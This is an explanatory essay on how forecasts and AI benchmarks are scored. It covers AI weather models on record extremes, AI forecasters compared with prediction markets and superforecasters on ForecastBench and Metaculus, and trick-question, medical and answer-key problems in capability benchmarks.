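Some users want to know how fast the probability of ever larger events declines, but even more careful scoring often can't ensure that the correct answer scores best. The tail index α, from the discussion of fat tails, measures this decline, though statisticians often use its reciprocal, the extreme value index. As *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains, Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that for such properties of the tail, there is often no scoring function that gives the correct value the best expected score.

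Suppose one forecast of flood damage follows a bell curve, and another is identical except for a one-in-a-million chance that the damage comes from a fat-tailed distribution. The probabilities in the two forecasts never differ by more than one in a million, so their Brier scores will be almost the same. Yet for sufficiently extreme damage, nearly all of the expected loss in the second forecast comes from the fat-tailed distribution, which the first forecast leaves out. This supports Taleb's complaint about scoring forecasts of catastrophes, although it doesn't affect questions such as whether the temperature will pass 40°C.

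### Are AI weather models worse at forecasting records?

AI weather models, which learn from decades of past weather, now match or beat physics-based models on average, so how well they forecast extremes has become a practical question. In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, did better than AI models on record heat, cold and wind. The final version appeared in *Science Advances* as *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). According to Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, the AI models' forecasts of a record's intensity got worse the further the event exceeded the previous record. Fischer called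 the results a "warning shot" against replacing traditional models too quickly.

An error that grows with the outcome is not enough to show that a forecast is defective. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, even the perfect forecast falls short by two thirds of the outcome's value on average, or about 1.3 for an outcome of 2 and 2 for an outcome of 3. The more a record exceeds expectations, the more luck probably contributed to it.

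The two kinds of model also produce different kinds of forecast. Developers usually train AI weather models to minimize squared error, which teaches them to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. If 36°C and 42°C are equally likely, such a model forecasts 39°C and doesn't predict a record above 40°C, even though there is a 50% chance of one. HRES is a single simulation, so it would forecast something like 36°C or 42°C.

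Biegert and colleagues, who include the first author of the earlier study, tested how much the choice of score matters. They compared HRES with three AI models on the same forecasts, made on 708 occasions in 2022 for one to ten days ahead. They counted a value as a record if it went beyond the 1979–2017 extreme for that place and month. When they scored only the observed records, HRES generally had the lowest error for heat, cold and wind, as in the earlier study. When they used a threshold-weighted squared error instead, HRES did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and the AI model Aurora was generally best.

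Their error rates for heat records explain much of the reversal. For every 100 records that occurred, the models produced:

| Model | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (AI) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES correctly forecast twice as many records as Aurora but raised nine times as many false alarms, which a test restricted to observed records doesn't count. Under the cost-loss model, HRES's warnings would be more useful than Aurora's to anyone whose precaution costs less than about 23% of the loss it prevents. Aurora's would be more useful when the precaution costs more than that.

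The threshold-weighted squared error isn't neutral either. If a model forecasts one degree above the record and the temperature ends up one degree below it, the penalty is three times as large as for the opposite mistake. This asymmetry arises because the score was designed for forecasts of the average, and it favors AI models trained to produce them. Anyone who fears a missed heatwave more than a false alarm would want the larger penalty to fall on the miss.

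Biegert and colleagues therefore measured separately how informative each model's forecasts were and how well calibrated they were. The models were similarly informative, though Pangu-Weather was somewhat behind, and most of the difference in scores came from calibration. A user could correct some of the calibration error by treating an Aurora forecast slightly below the record as a warning. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), by several of the same researchers, recalibrated every model's forecasts before scoring them. GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, were then the most informative in most settings, even at record thresholds. These results show how good the forecasts could be after correction, which may be better than what users get now.

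Selecting observed records clearly biased the comparison for heat, because HRES forecast about 1.5 heat records for every one that occurred. Selection is a weaker explanation for the cold and wind results, where HRES forecast records about as often as they occurred and still had the lowest error on them. Forecasting records at the right frequency isn't enough to produce the lowest error. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, a forecaster who reported one random draw from the perfect distribution would predict extremes exactly as often as they occur. But her squared error on the top 5% of outcomes would be about 2.8, compared with 2.1 for the perfect forecast, because the random scatter adds 0.67.

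The AI models may therefore have understated cold and wind records by more than averaging requires. On a conference poster, Zhang (2025) attributed the AI models' weakness to neural networks' difficulty extrapolating beyond their training data. The poster also plotted precision, the share of predicted records that came true, so the original study covered false alarms to some extent. The data may also have favored HRES. Biegert and colleagues acknowledge that the weather maps they used as the truth are closely connected to HRES.

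### Comparing probabilities with probabilities

A fairer comparison uses ensembles, sets of forecasts that together give probabilities. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. It scores temperature forecasts over land throughout 2022, using thresholds fixed in advance from historical data. For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% lower than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% lower. Both also did better on the threshold-weighted CRPS.

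The AI ensembles' tails were well calibrated too. Records were about 3% less common than WeatherNext 2 implied (an occurrence ratio of about 0.97), but 48% more common than the physics-based ensemble implied (a ratio of 1.48). Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of all records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

Weather services usually correct their ensembles statistically, so Wessel and colleagues also tested a corrected version. When judged only on records that happened, it was about as good as the AI ensembles, with 9% to 16% of records above all its forecasts. But its occurrence ratio was 0.72, meaning it predicted roughly 39% more records than occurred, which looking only at observed records had again hidden. Its Brier score for records was only 14% better than the uncorrected ensemble's.

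The ranking depended partly on which temperature dataset was treated as the truth. One standard dataset contained about 796,000 heat records for 2022 and another about 623,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. The AI ensembles had a clear lead when scored against the first dataset, which resembled the data used to fine-tune them. The physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score against the second dataset for records three days ahead, at a time when it was night over most land. Measurements from 5,778 weather stations supported the AI ensembles. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for station records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's three days ahead, and 19% better twelve hours later.

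This is strong evidence that the best AI ensembles forecast record heat better than the physics-based ensemble of 2022, but it covers one year and one variable. Zhang and colleagues note that AI models have forecast tropical cyclone tracks more accurately than HRES, but have made larger errors than physics-based models in forecasting cyclone intensity. A local heat record is a fairly mild test of extrapolation, because a model's training data may include similar temperatures from elsewhere or from another month.

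A harder test is to forecast a "gray swan", an event that is physically possible but has no counterpart in the training data, such as a tropical cyclone stronger than any the model has seen. Researchers can create this test by removing the strongest events from the training data, retraining the model and asking it to forecast them. They would still need to include weaker storms that might have intensified but did not, because otherwise a model could pass by forecasting that every storm will become extreme. Wessel and colleagues recommend such retraining experiments and say their own results do not rule out a failure to extrapolate.

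## Do AI forecasters know anything the market does not?

An AI system can forecast elections and wars about as well as a prediction market by copying the market's price, even if it knows nothing else about them. A copied forecast of 80% gets the same Brier score as an 80% forecast that took days of research. To find out whether a system knows more than the market, testers have to compare its score with the score the market's price would have earned alone. Most of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of questions about future events.

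### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from data series. One was whether a measure of expected inflation would be higher a year later. The other half are market questions, which come from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. Metaculus publishes a crowd forecast instead of a traded price, but ForecastBench treats the two alike. A forecaster's overall score is the average of their scores on the two halves.

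Bastani and colleagues describe two leaderboards. On the Baseline board, models answer the market questions without seeing prices or using tools. On the Tournament board, entrants can use any method, including search and fine-tuning, and each market question comes with a price, which is usually about ten days old by the time forecasts are due. The superforecasters who took part in July 2024 also saw prices. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

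The Tournament board adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the market's Brier score on the same questions, using the price on the day forecasts were due. It then adds the market's average Brier score across all questions and converts the result to the Brier Index:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(forecaster's Brier score − market's on the same questions + market's on all questions))

Higher is better, and someone who answered every question with 50% would score 50.

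### Copying the price

In October 2025 the best AI model on the Tournament board was GPT-4.5, although it was eight months old and had several newer rivals. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. They concluded that copying the price works because markets are accurate, but is weak evidence of a model's abilities.

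A high correlation doesn't prove copying, since two good forecasters will often agree. Better evidence comes from giving the same models the same questions with and without the market price. ForecastBench does this with its own baseline models, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post based on the benchmark's public data and code, compares 30 such runs. The median score on market questions was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with the price. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so the models' adjustments made the forecasts worse on average.

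Vaticinus Research found the same pattern in the July 2024 round. The most accurate of 130 model configurations was a version of GPT-4o that had the market price in its prompt, and 14 of the top 15 had it too. GPT-4o's Brier score was 0.100, worse than the 0.069 for the price alone. GPT-4o ranked first mainly because its changes to the price reduced accuracy the least, so a reader who saw only the leaderboard would have wrongly concluded that it was the best forecaster.

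### The claim of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems from xAI, Google DeepMind and the forecasting company Cassi AI were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The institute considers these questions the better test of humanlike skill because they often require judgment about one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up data and calculating base rates.

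The leading systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, but that doesn't show that they are equally good. The p-values ranged from 0.14 to 0.41, so gaps as large as those observed would often arise by chance between equally good forecasters. The institute itself described the results as more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead. It also pointed out that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable over time. It planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

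Dominus asked a different question, which was whether anyone on the board had beaten the market. He tested 527 entries that each had at least 50 resolved market questions. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. His figures for August 2026 put the main results on one scale:

| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index |
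|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| ForecastBench's baseline models without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price in the prompt | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Cassi and the superforecasters beat the market in these data, by 0.022 and 0.017 Brier points, and each passes a significance test that ignores the other 526 entries. Dominus argues that this test is fair because other people had singled them out before he ran his analysis. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as its human benchmark in 2024. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute named because it was already near the top of the same leaderboard. Two entries are this clearly ahead of the market, which is about the number Dominus would expect from luck alone.

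The figure of 442 makes the models look worse than they were. Dominus says these entries did worse than the price they were given, but his test uses ForecastBench's adjusted score, which compares them with the price on the due date, ten days later. News over those ten days had improved the price's Brier score from 0.084 to 0.077, so even an exact copy of the older price would have scored worse than the later one. When he compared the entries on the published leaderboard with the older price instead, 204 of 273, or about three quarters, still scored no better than copying it.

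The index is also a poor guide to progress over time. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although they made no new forecasts. It fell because the formula adds the market's average Brier score across all questions to everyone's Brier score, and that average rose from 0.056 to 0.077 as harder questions resolved. Someone who compared Cassi's 76.6 in August with the superforecasters' 80.3 in April would wrongly conclude that the humans were ahead.

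About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If the price is 97% and the event happens, a forecaster can beat the market by at most 0.03², or 0.0009 Brier points. If the event doesn't happen, a forecaster who predicted this can beat the market by up to 0.94. A forecaster who knows more than the market therefore gains almost nothing on these questions except in the rare cases where the market is badly wrong, and a system could go a long time without meeting one.

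### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the parity claim a week after it appeared. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but some of its objections are sound. The human forecasts were two years old and came from individuals who worked largely alone and had little chance to update, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment also cites earlier trials in which teams did better than individuals. The humans in the comparison therefore probably did worse than they could have.

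It also objected that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, could be answered from data, much like dataset questions. It noted that the institute's July post did not discuss copying, though its earlier post had documented the problem.

Good Judgment pointed to a *Financial Times* test that compared forecasts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions with the market's. An AI system did about as well as the market, and the explanation it generated for one forecast included the words "relied heavily on market-based trackers". According to Good Judgment, superforecasters did better, and in September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. On the information score, a correct forecast of 100% gains only 0.12 bits against a market at 92%, and a wrong one would have lost infinitely many. A few such decisions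 can't show that 100% was a better forecast than 97%.

### How much do models add to the price?

Vaticinus Research used incremental log-likelihood to measure how much adding a model's forecasts to the market's improves the fit. Across 25 ForecastBench rounds and about 371,000 forecasts, the average gain was 0.0012 nats per question, which is practically nothing. It did not grow between 2024 and 2026, even though the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and its successors. Putting the market price in the prompt made little difference to the gain, so the models that copied the price had almost no independent knowledge that copying could have hidden.

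The figure for superforecasters was 0.091 nats, about 75 times as much. The gap persisted when Vaticinus Research scored both groups on the same 56 questions, with superforecasters adding 0.084 nats and the models −0.003. Given the margin of error, the true gap could be anywhere from 0.004 to 0.177 nats.

The human figure comes from 23 people in a single round, and part of it may reflect fresher news rather than better judgment. On the 56 questions, Vaticinus Research gives the market a Brier score of 0.131 and the superforecasters' median 0.087, a lead of 0.044. Dominus, who used the price on the due date for 57 questions from the same round, gives the market 0.100 and the superforecasters 0.083, a lead of 0.017. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Vaticinus Research used an older price. If so, more than half of the superforecasters' lead could come from events after that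 price was recorded, which the price on the due date already reflected.

The estimate for models covers only ForecastBench's standard set. Many of those models had no access to current news, so they were unlikely to have information that traders lacked. Systems with search and other tools, which outside teams submitted, added 0.0040 nats on average. That is more than three times as much as the standard models added, but nearly all of it came from one round.

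### Systems that search

The best evidence that AI can add information to a market's forecast comes from the AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Several AI agents research a question separately, a supervising agent looks up the facts they disagree about, and a statistical correction moves the combined forecast away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. The researchers tested the system on 322 markets in politics, economics and technology, with forecasts for five dates in each.

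The AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.126, worse than the market's 0.111. But a weighted average of their forecasts scored 0.106, better than either alone. The best weights were about two thirds for the market and one third for the system, so a market forecast of 60% and a system forecast of 90% would combine to 70%. The 95% interval for the system's weight ran from 0.12 to 0.47, so it is unlikely that its forecasts added nothing to the market's. However, five forecasts on the same market are not independent, so the evidence is weaker than the total of 1,610 forecasts suggests.

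This was a backtest on events that were already over, so the researchers had to keep the outcomes from the system. They estimate that 1.65% of its search results revealed later information. On ForecastBench questions, assuming the worst about every suspicious case changed the Brier score by 0.0007, much less than the gain of about 0.005 from combining the system with the market. They did not report the same check for the 322 markets. In a live test, where leaks were impossible, the system scored 0.100 on 64 markets against the market's 0.111, but 64 markets are too few to show which is more accurate. Without search, the system scored 0.361, far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

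A more recent system reports a stronger overall result but provides weaker evidence about markets. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Kevin Murphy, 2026) describes an AI agent that keeps a written summary of the evidence and a running probability, and updates both after each search. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, it beat a simple baseline by 3.4 index points overall, a statistically significant gain. The baseline used the market price for market questions and base rates for dataset questions.

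Most of that gain came from the dataset questions, where the system beat the base rates by 4.5 points. On the market questions, where it could see the price, it beat the market by 2.3 points, which was not significant. It was 0.1 points behind the market in the October 2025 round and 5.1 ahead in the November round. The system clearly added information beyond the base rates, but the evidence that it added any beyond the market price comes from 200 questions, and mostly from one of the two rounds.

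### What models know without help

Models that can't see a market price or search the web do only slightly better than base rates. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models only the wording of questions from Polymarket. On about 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, always stating the base rate gave a Brier score of 0.216 (lower is better). Four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than the base rate.

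Some of the Claude models may have reproduced outcomes from their training data instead of forecasting them. Li and colleagues used one cutoff date for all the models, but the training data for Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran until January 2026 and could have included some of the outcomes. This can't explain the whole improvement, because Claude Opus 4.1 improved the most and its training data ended in March 2025. The newer Opus 4.6 did slightly worse on the same questions.

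The study didn't compare the models with Polymarket's prices, so it didn't directly test whether they could beat the market. It does show that a Brier score can be misleading by itself. A score of 0.19 is well below the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%, but more than half of that difference comes from knowing how often Polymarket questions resolve "yes".

### Professionals against bots

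Metaculus runs a more controlled contest called FutureEval. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. Bots that search the web could still find market prices for similar questions.

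The professionals' lead over the bots has almost disappeared. In the second quarter of 2025 it was 20 points per question, which on a yes-or-no question is roughly the difference between giving the true outcome a 61% chance and a 50% chance. The lead was 1.25 points over 99 questions in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Neither of the 2026 leads was statistically significant. The spring result was compatible with anything from a professional lead of 4.9 points to a bot lead of 2.4, so it doesn't show an exact tie, but the bots had clearly caught up a great deal. In July 2026 Good Judgment stated that the professionals had won every one of these contests "by a large margin", but the spring results, released in September, made that statement out of date.

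The spring contest also shows how much weighing answers instead of counting them can affect the result. The professionals scored better on 64% of the questions, so they would have won comfortably on a simple count. The bots nearly matched them overall because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

The best individual forecasters are still people. Four of the ten professionals outscored every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team doesn't help. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points because the weak bots made the median worse.

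AI systems have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest open to people and bots. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time.

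It is unclear whether the bots in the Cup could see the crowd's forecast, which Metaculus normally displays. If they could, the result is weaker evidence of independent knowledge. Repeating the crowd's forecast usually earns a respectable score, because a combined forecast tends to beat the individual forecasts in it. But it would probably not be enough to win, because a contestant who only repeats the crowd can't outscore people who correctly depart from it.

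Luck also matters a lot, because a Cup has only about fifty questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) likened such results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen and had come to believe that AI forecasters were close to the best humans. FutureEval is the better test of whether bots can match people without copying them, but it doesn't compare either side with a market price. Both teams could know a good deal that traders don't, or very little, and still nearly tie.

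Most questions that people want answered have no market. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) argues that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on traditional questions, and that the next step is to test them on less familiar kinds, such as conditional forecasts. One example is how a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. A model usually can't copy the answer to a question like that, but the tester usually has no market price to use as a baseline. If the Democrats lose, there will also be no outcome to score.

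## Do capability benchmarks notice when the obvious answer is wrong?

Most capability benchmarks give a correct answer the same credit whether or not it was the obvious one. They penalize a model for relying on obvious answers only if they include enough questions where those answers are wrong.

### Answering without the question

Picking the most common answer helps little on a typical multiple-choice benchmark. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) includes a baseline that picks whichever option was most often correct in the training data, without using the question. It got 28% of 3,842 questions right, while random guessing among four options would get 25%.

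A model can do much better by comparing the options with one another. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option with the question hidden. To compare its results across benchmarks with different numbers of options, we can use a formula from *ArchitectureIQ* (2026). It assumes that a model knows a share *a* of the answers and guesses among *k* options on the rest:

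accuracy = a + (1 − a) / k

Peirce made the same assumption in 1884 with his infallible and ignorant witnesses. Solving for *a* gives the last column:

| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy with the question hidden | Share "known" (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4 | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10 | 41% | 34% |
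| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51% | 46% |

MMLU-Pro gives ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, so guessing should succeed less often. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options, and the trained model seems to have learned to recognize them.

These figures don't show how much of an ordinary model's score comes from such shortcuts. The same small model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro without the special training, and a model that can see the question may not use the shortcuts. Chandak and colleagues recommend removing the options and having a second model compare the free-form answer with the reference answer. Doing this changed the rankings of several models. But a question without options can still have an obvious answer, so the change doesn't solve the whole problem.

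### Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

Some testers alter a well-known puzzle so that its usual answer is wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested models on 149 such variants of 25 classic puzzles and found that they often repeated the usual answer. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) rewrote 97 puzzles to make them trivial, and every model did better on the difficult originals.

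Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, repeated the experiment with newer models and with people. One of their 30 riddles asks how a cowboy could ride into town on Sunday, stay one night and ride out on Sunday. (His horse is called Sunday.) In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered each riddle ten times, and 100 people answered six riddles each:

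| | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 91.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1% | 43.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 30.1% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

Across both kinds of riddle, the models averaged 67.9% and people 65.8%, so plain accuracy would make them look almost the same. It would also hide that Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of the nine models on the originals and last on the altered versions.

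Memorization explains part of the pattern. The more accurately a model could complete a riddle from its opening words, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. But a model can know the usual answer without giving it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorized as many riddles nearly word for word as Claude Opus 4.6, and it still got 91% of the altered ones right.

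*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) included a version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether a game-show contestant should switch doors, in which the usual answer, to switch, was wrong. Several models still said "switch". The models answered without extended reasoning, which probably matters a good deal. Across the altered problems, the models that didn't reason step by step did worst.

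### Walking to the car wash

In early 2026, this question became a popular test of common sense: if the car wash is 100 meters away, should you walk or drive? You should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) compared the probabilities that seven models gave to "walk" and "drive" as an immediate answer, and six preferred "walk" in every phrasing of the question.

The paper then varied the distance. A model that understood that the task required the car would choose to drive at any distance. But each model's preference for walking fell with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, though it was weaker at every distance. The models were weighing the need for the car against the distance.

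Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions whose obvious answer is wrong, such as requests to plan a task that involves carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the problem and did not go along with it 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time, and eight models did so less than 30% of the time.

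Those low scores partly reflect how the questions were chosen. A strong reasoning model tried each candidate question, and only questions it failed could enter the benchmark. If the model avoided the trap, another model rewrote the question to hide the trap better. Wu and colleagues say their benchmark is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often those weaknesses occur in everyday use. They also found that adding a short instruction greatly reduced the failures.

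On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, the best models have caught up with people. SimpleBench reports scores of 81.9% for Claude Fable and 83.7% for people. Tabbit lists later scores of 86.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 86.5% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. The human figure comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each, so its margin of error is at least 5 points. These results are good evidence that the newest models match ordinary people on such questions, but not that they are better.

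### When clinical habits mislead

Doctors also get stuck on familiar answers. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, in which a habit that usually works stops people from seeing that the present case is different. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces mARC-QA, a test built to produce the effect in AI models.

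One benchmark has 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one question, a patient takes a blood thinner, which normally suggests a bleed in the brain, but the patient has no brain. In others, the numbers are close to the usual threshold for treatment, but that threshold doesn't apply in context. About half of the questions include an option to seek more information, which is often the right choice when a familiar treatment looks tempting.

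DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the models in the original study, at 52%, while five physicians averaged 66%. In January 2026, several of the same researchers reported in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues) that strong reasoning models had reached human level on the test. The questions were public by then, so some models may have been trained on them.

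The researchers separately analyzed the questions that most physicians missed, which comes close to measuring how surprising a correct answer would be to experts. In the original study, DeepSeek-R1 got 51% of these 20 questions right. In the 2026 study, the five best models correctly answered, with high confidence, 55% to 70% of the questions that physicians most often missed. A model that only repeated the usual medical opinion could not have done this.

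A larger test had less encouraging results, although it used models from 2025. For *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took 5,383 patient descriptions and had a language model replace the few details that decided the diagnosis, so that a different diagnosis became correct. GPT-5 diagnosed 54% of the original patients correctly. For the altered versions of those patients, it repeated the old diagnosis 52% of the time, switched to the right one 29% of the time and named another disease in the remaining 19%.

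The 52% overstates the effect of habit. In the original cases, two diseases had almost the same probability, so a model that picked between them at random would also repeat its first diagnosis half the time. When GPT-5 named one of the two diseases, it chose its first diagnosis 64% of the time. This suggests some bias toward it, but many of the errors could be ordinary confusion.

The choice of measure also affects which model looks best. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, repeated the old diagnosis less often than GPT-5 (37% of the time versus 52%), but it also got both versions right for fewer patients (3% versus 16%).

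### Keeping only the questions that models miss

A tester can write many questions and keep those that existing models get wrong, instead of inventing traps. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, were chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and the testers later filtered some of them against newer models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions, also rejected submissions that leading models could answer.

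This is a rough way of selecting for surprise, with an older model as the baseline. But one miss doesn't prove that the older model gave the correct answer a low probability. A question it answers correctly half the time has an even chance of passing the filter. If the same model later retook all the questions of this kind that it had missed, it would get about half of them right without having improved.

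The filter also collects mistakes in the answer key. Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 questions, 2% of which have wrong keys, and a model misses 10% of the sound ones. The model will "miss" nearly all of the 20 questions with wrong keys, because its correct answers don't match the key. It will also miss 98 of the 980 sound questions. The tester keeps 118 questions, and 20 of them, or 17%, have wrong keys. In general, with *e* for the original share of wrong keys and *m* for the share of sound questions that the model misses:

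share of kept questions with wrong keys = e / (e + (1 − e) × m)

The problem gets worse as the filtering model improves. If the model misses only 2% of the sound questions, about half of the kept questions have wrong answer keys.

Audits of Humanity's Last Exam have found error rates of this size. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of the 99 physics questions its researchers reviewed closely had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. That is close to the 17% in the example, but the original error rate need not have been 2%. If the models had missed half of the sound submissions instead of a tenth, the same 17% would imply an original error rate of about 9%.

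Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They approved 668 questions as written, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies the answer, so not all 1,143 revised questions had wrong keys.

Their test results allow a better estimate. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose by 7.8 points across all text-only questions, and by 29.9 points on those whose wording or answer had changed. The unchanged questions should contribute nothing to the gain, so the changed ones must make up about 7.8 / 29.9, or 26%, of the text-only questions. The same calculation gives 24% to 29% for the other models. Some changes only fixed ambiguous wording or formatting, so the share of wrong answer keys is lower. The reviewers also consulted answers from AI models, which may have biased some corrections toward answers that models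 already gave.

The corrections barely affected the overall ranking. On the changed questions alone, however, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

A score that gives more credit for surprising correct answers would make errors in the answer key more damaging. If a reference model assigns the key's answer a 1% probability, any model that matches the key earns 6.6 bits, even if the key is wrong. The easiest way to match a wrong key is to have seen it in training, so the largest rewards could go to models that memorized errors. Testers who use such scores should start by checking the answers in the key that the reference model rated least likely.

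The selection also becomes outdated. According to AI Stats, Claude Fable 5 scored 64.5% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools in June 2026. Many answers that were surprising relative to the filter models are therefore no longer surprising relative to current ones.

### Diagnosing rare diseases

A correct diagnosis of a rare disease is clearly both valuable and surprising. The European Union calls a disease rare if it affects no more than one person in 2,000, so a correct diagnosis has a surprisal of at least about 11 bits against the base rate. Researchers can test this skill by giving a model confirmed cases of rare diseases, but such a test leaves out false alarms, the same flaw described earlier for extreme weather.

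Suppose 50 of 100,000 patients have a certain rare disease. One system flags 45 of them, along with 1,000 patients who don't have it. Another flags 30 of them, along with 20 who don't have it. On a test made up entirely of patients with the disease, the first system scores 90% and the second 60%. But only about 4% of the first system's warnings are correct, compared with 60% of the second's, so the first is the better choice only if false alarms are easy to follow up.

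Chen and colleagues avoid part of this problem by pairing each expected diagnosis with an unexpected one, so a model that always named the less likely disease would fail the original cases, where the expected diagnosis is correct. But their 49 diseases are mostly common, and they say the effect in rare diseases remains to be explored.

Asking only for a final diagnosis also limits a benchmark. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* found that models were consistently worse at listing possible diagnoses than at naming the final one, and tended to settle on a single answer too early. It warns that benchmarks that reward only the final answer may encourage this. A rare disease often belongs on the list well before it is the most likely explanation.

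The information score can give a model credit for suggesting a rare disease as a possible diagnosis. If the model raises the probability of a disease from one in 2,000 to 5% and the patient has it, the model gains log₂(0.05 × 2,000), or 6.6 bits. If the patient doesn't have it, the model loses only 0.07 bits.

### Predicting research results

A model that could predict unexpected results would help anyone choosing which experiments to run. BrainBench, a neuroscience test described in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo et al., 2024), presents two versions of a study's abstract, the original and one with a changed result. On average, language models picked the original 81% of the time, and human experts 63%.

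The test counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's answer. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per word or word fragment, so it is lower for text that is more predictable to the model. A model therefore gets a question wrong whenever the true finding is less predictable to it than the false one. It can still be right about findings that surprise people, but the headline figures don't separate these findings from the ones experts expected.

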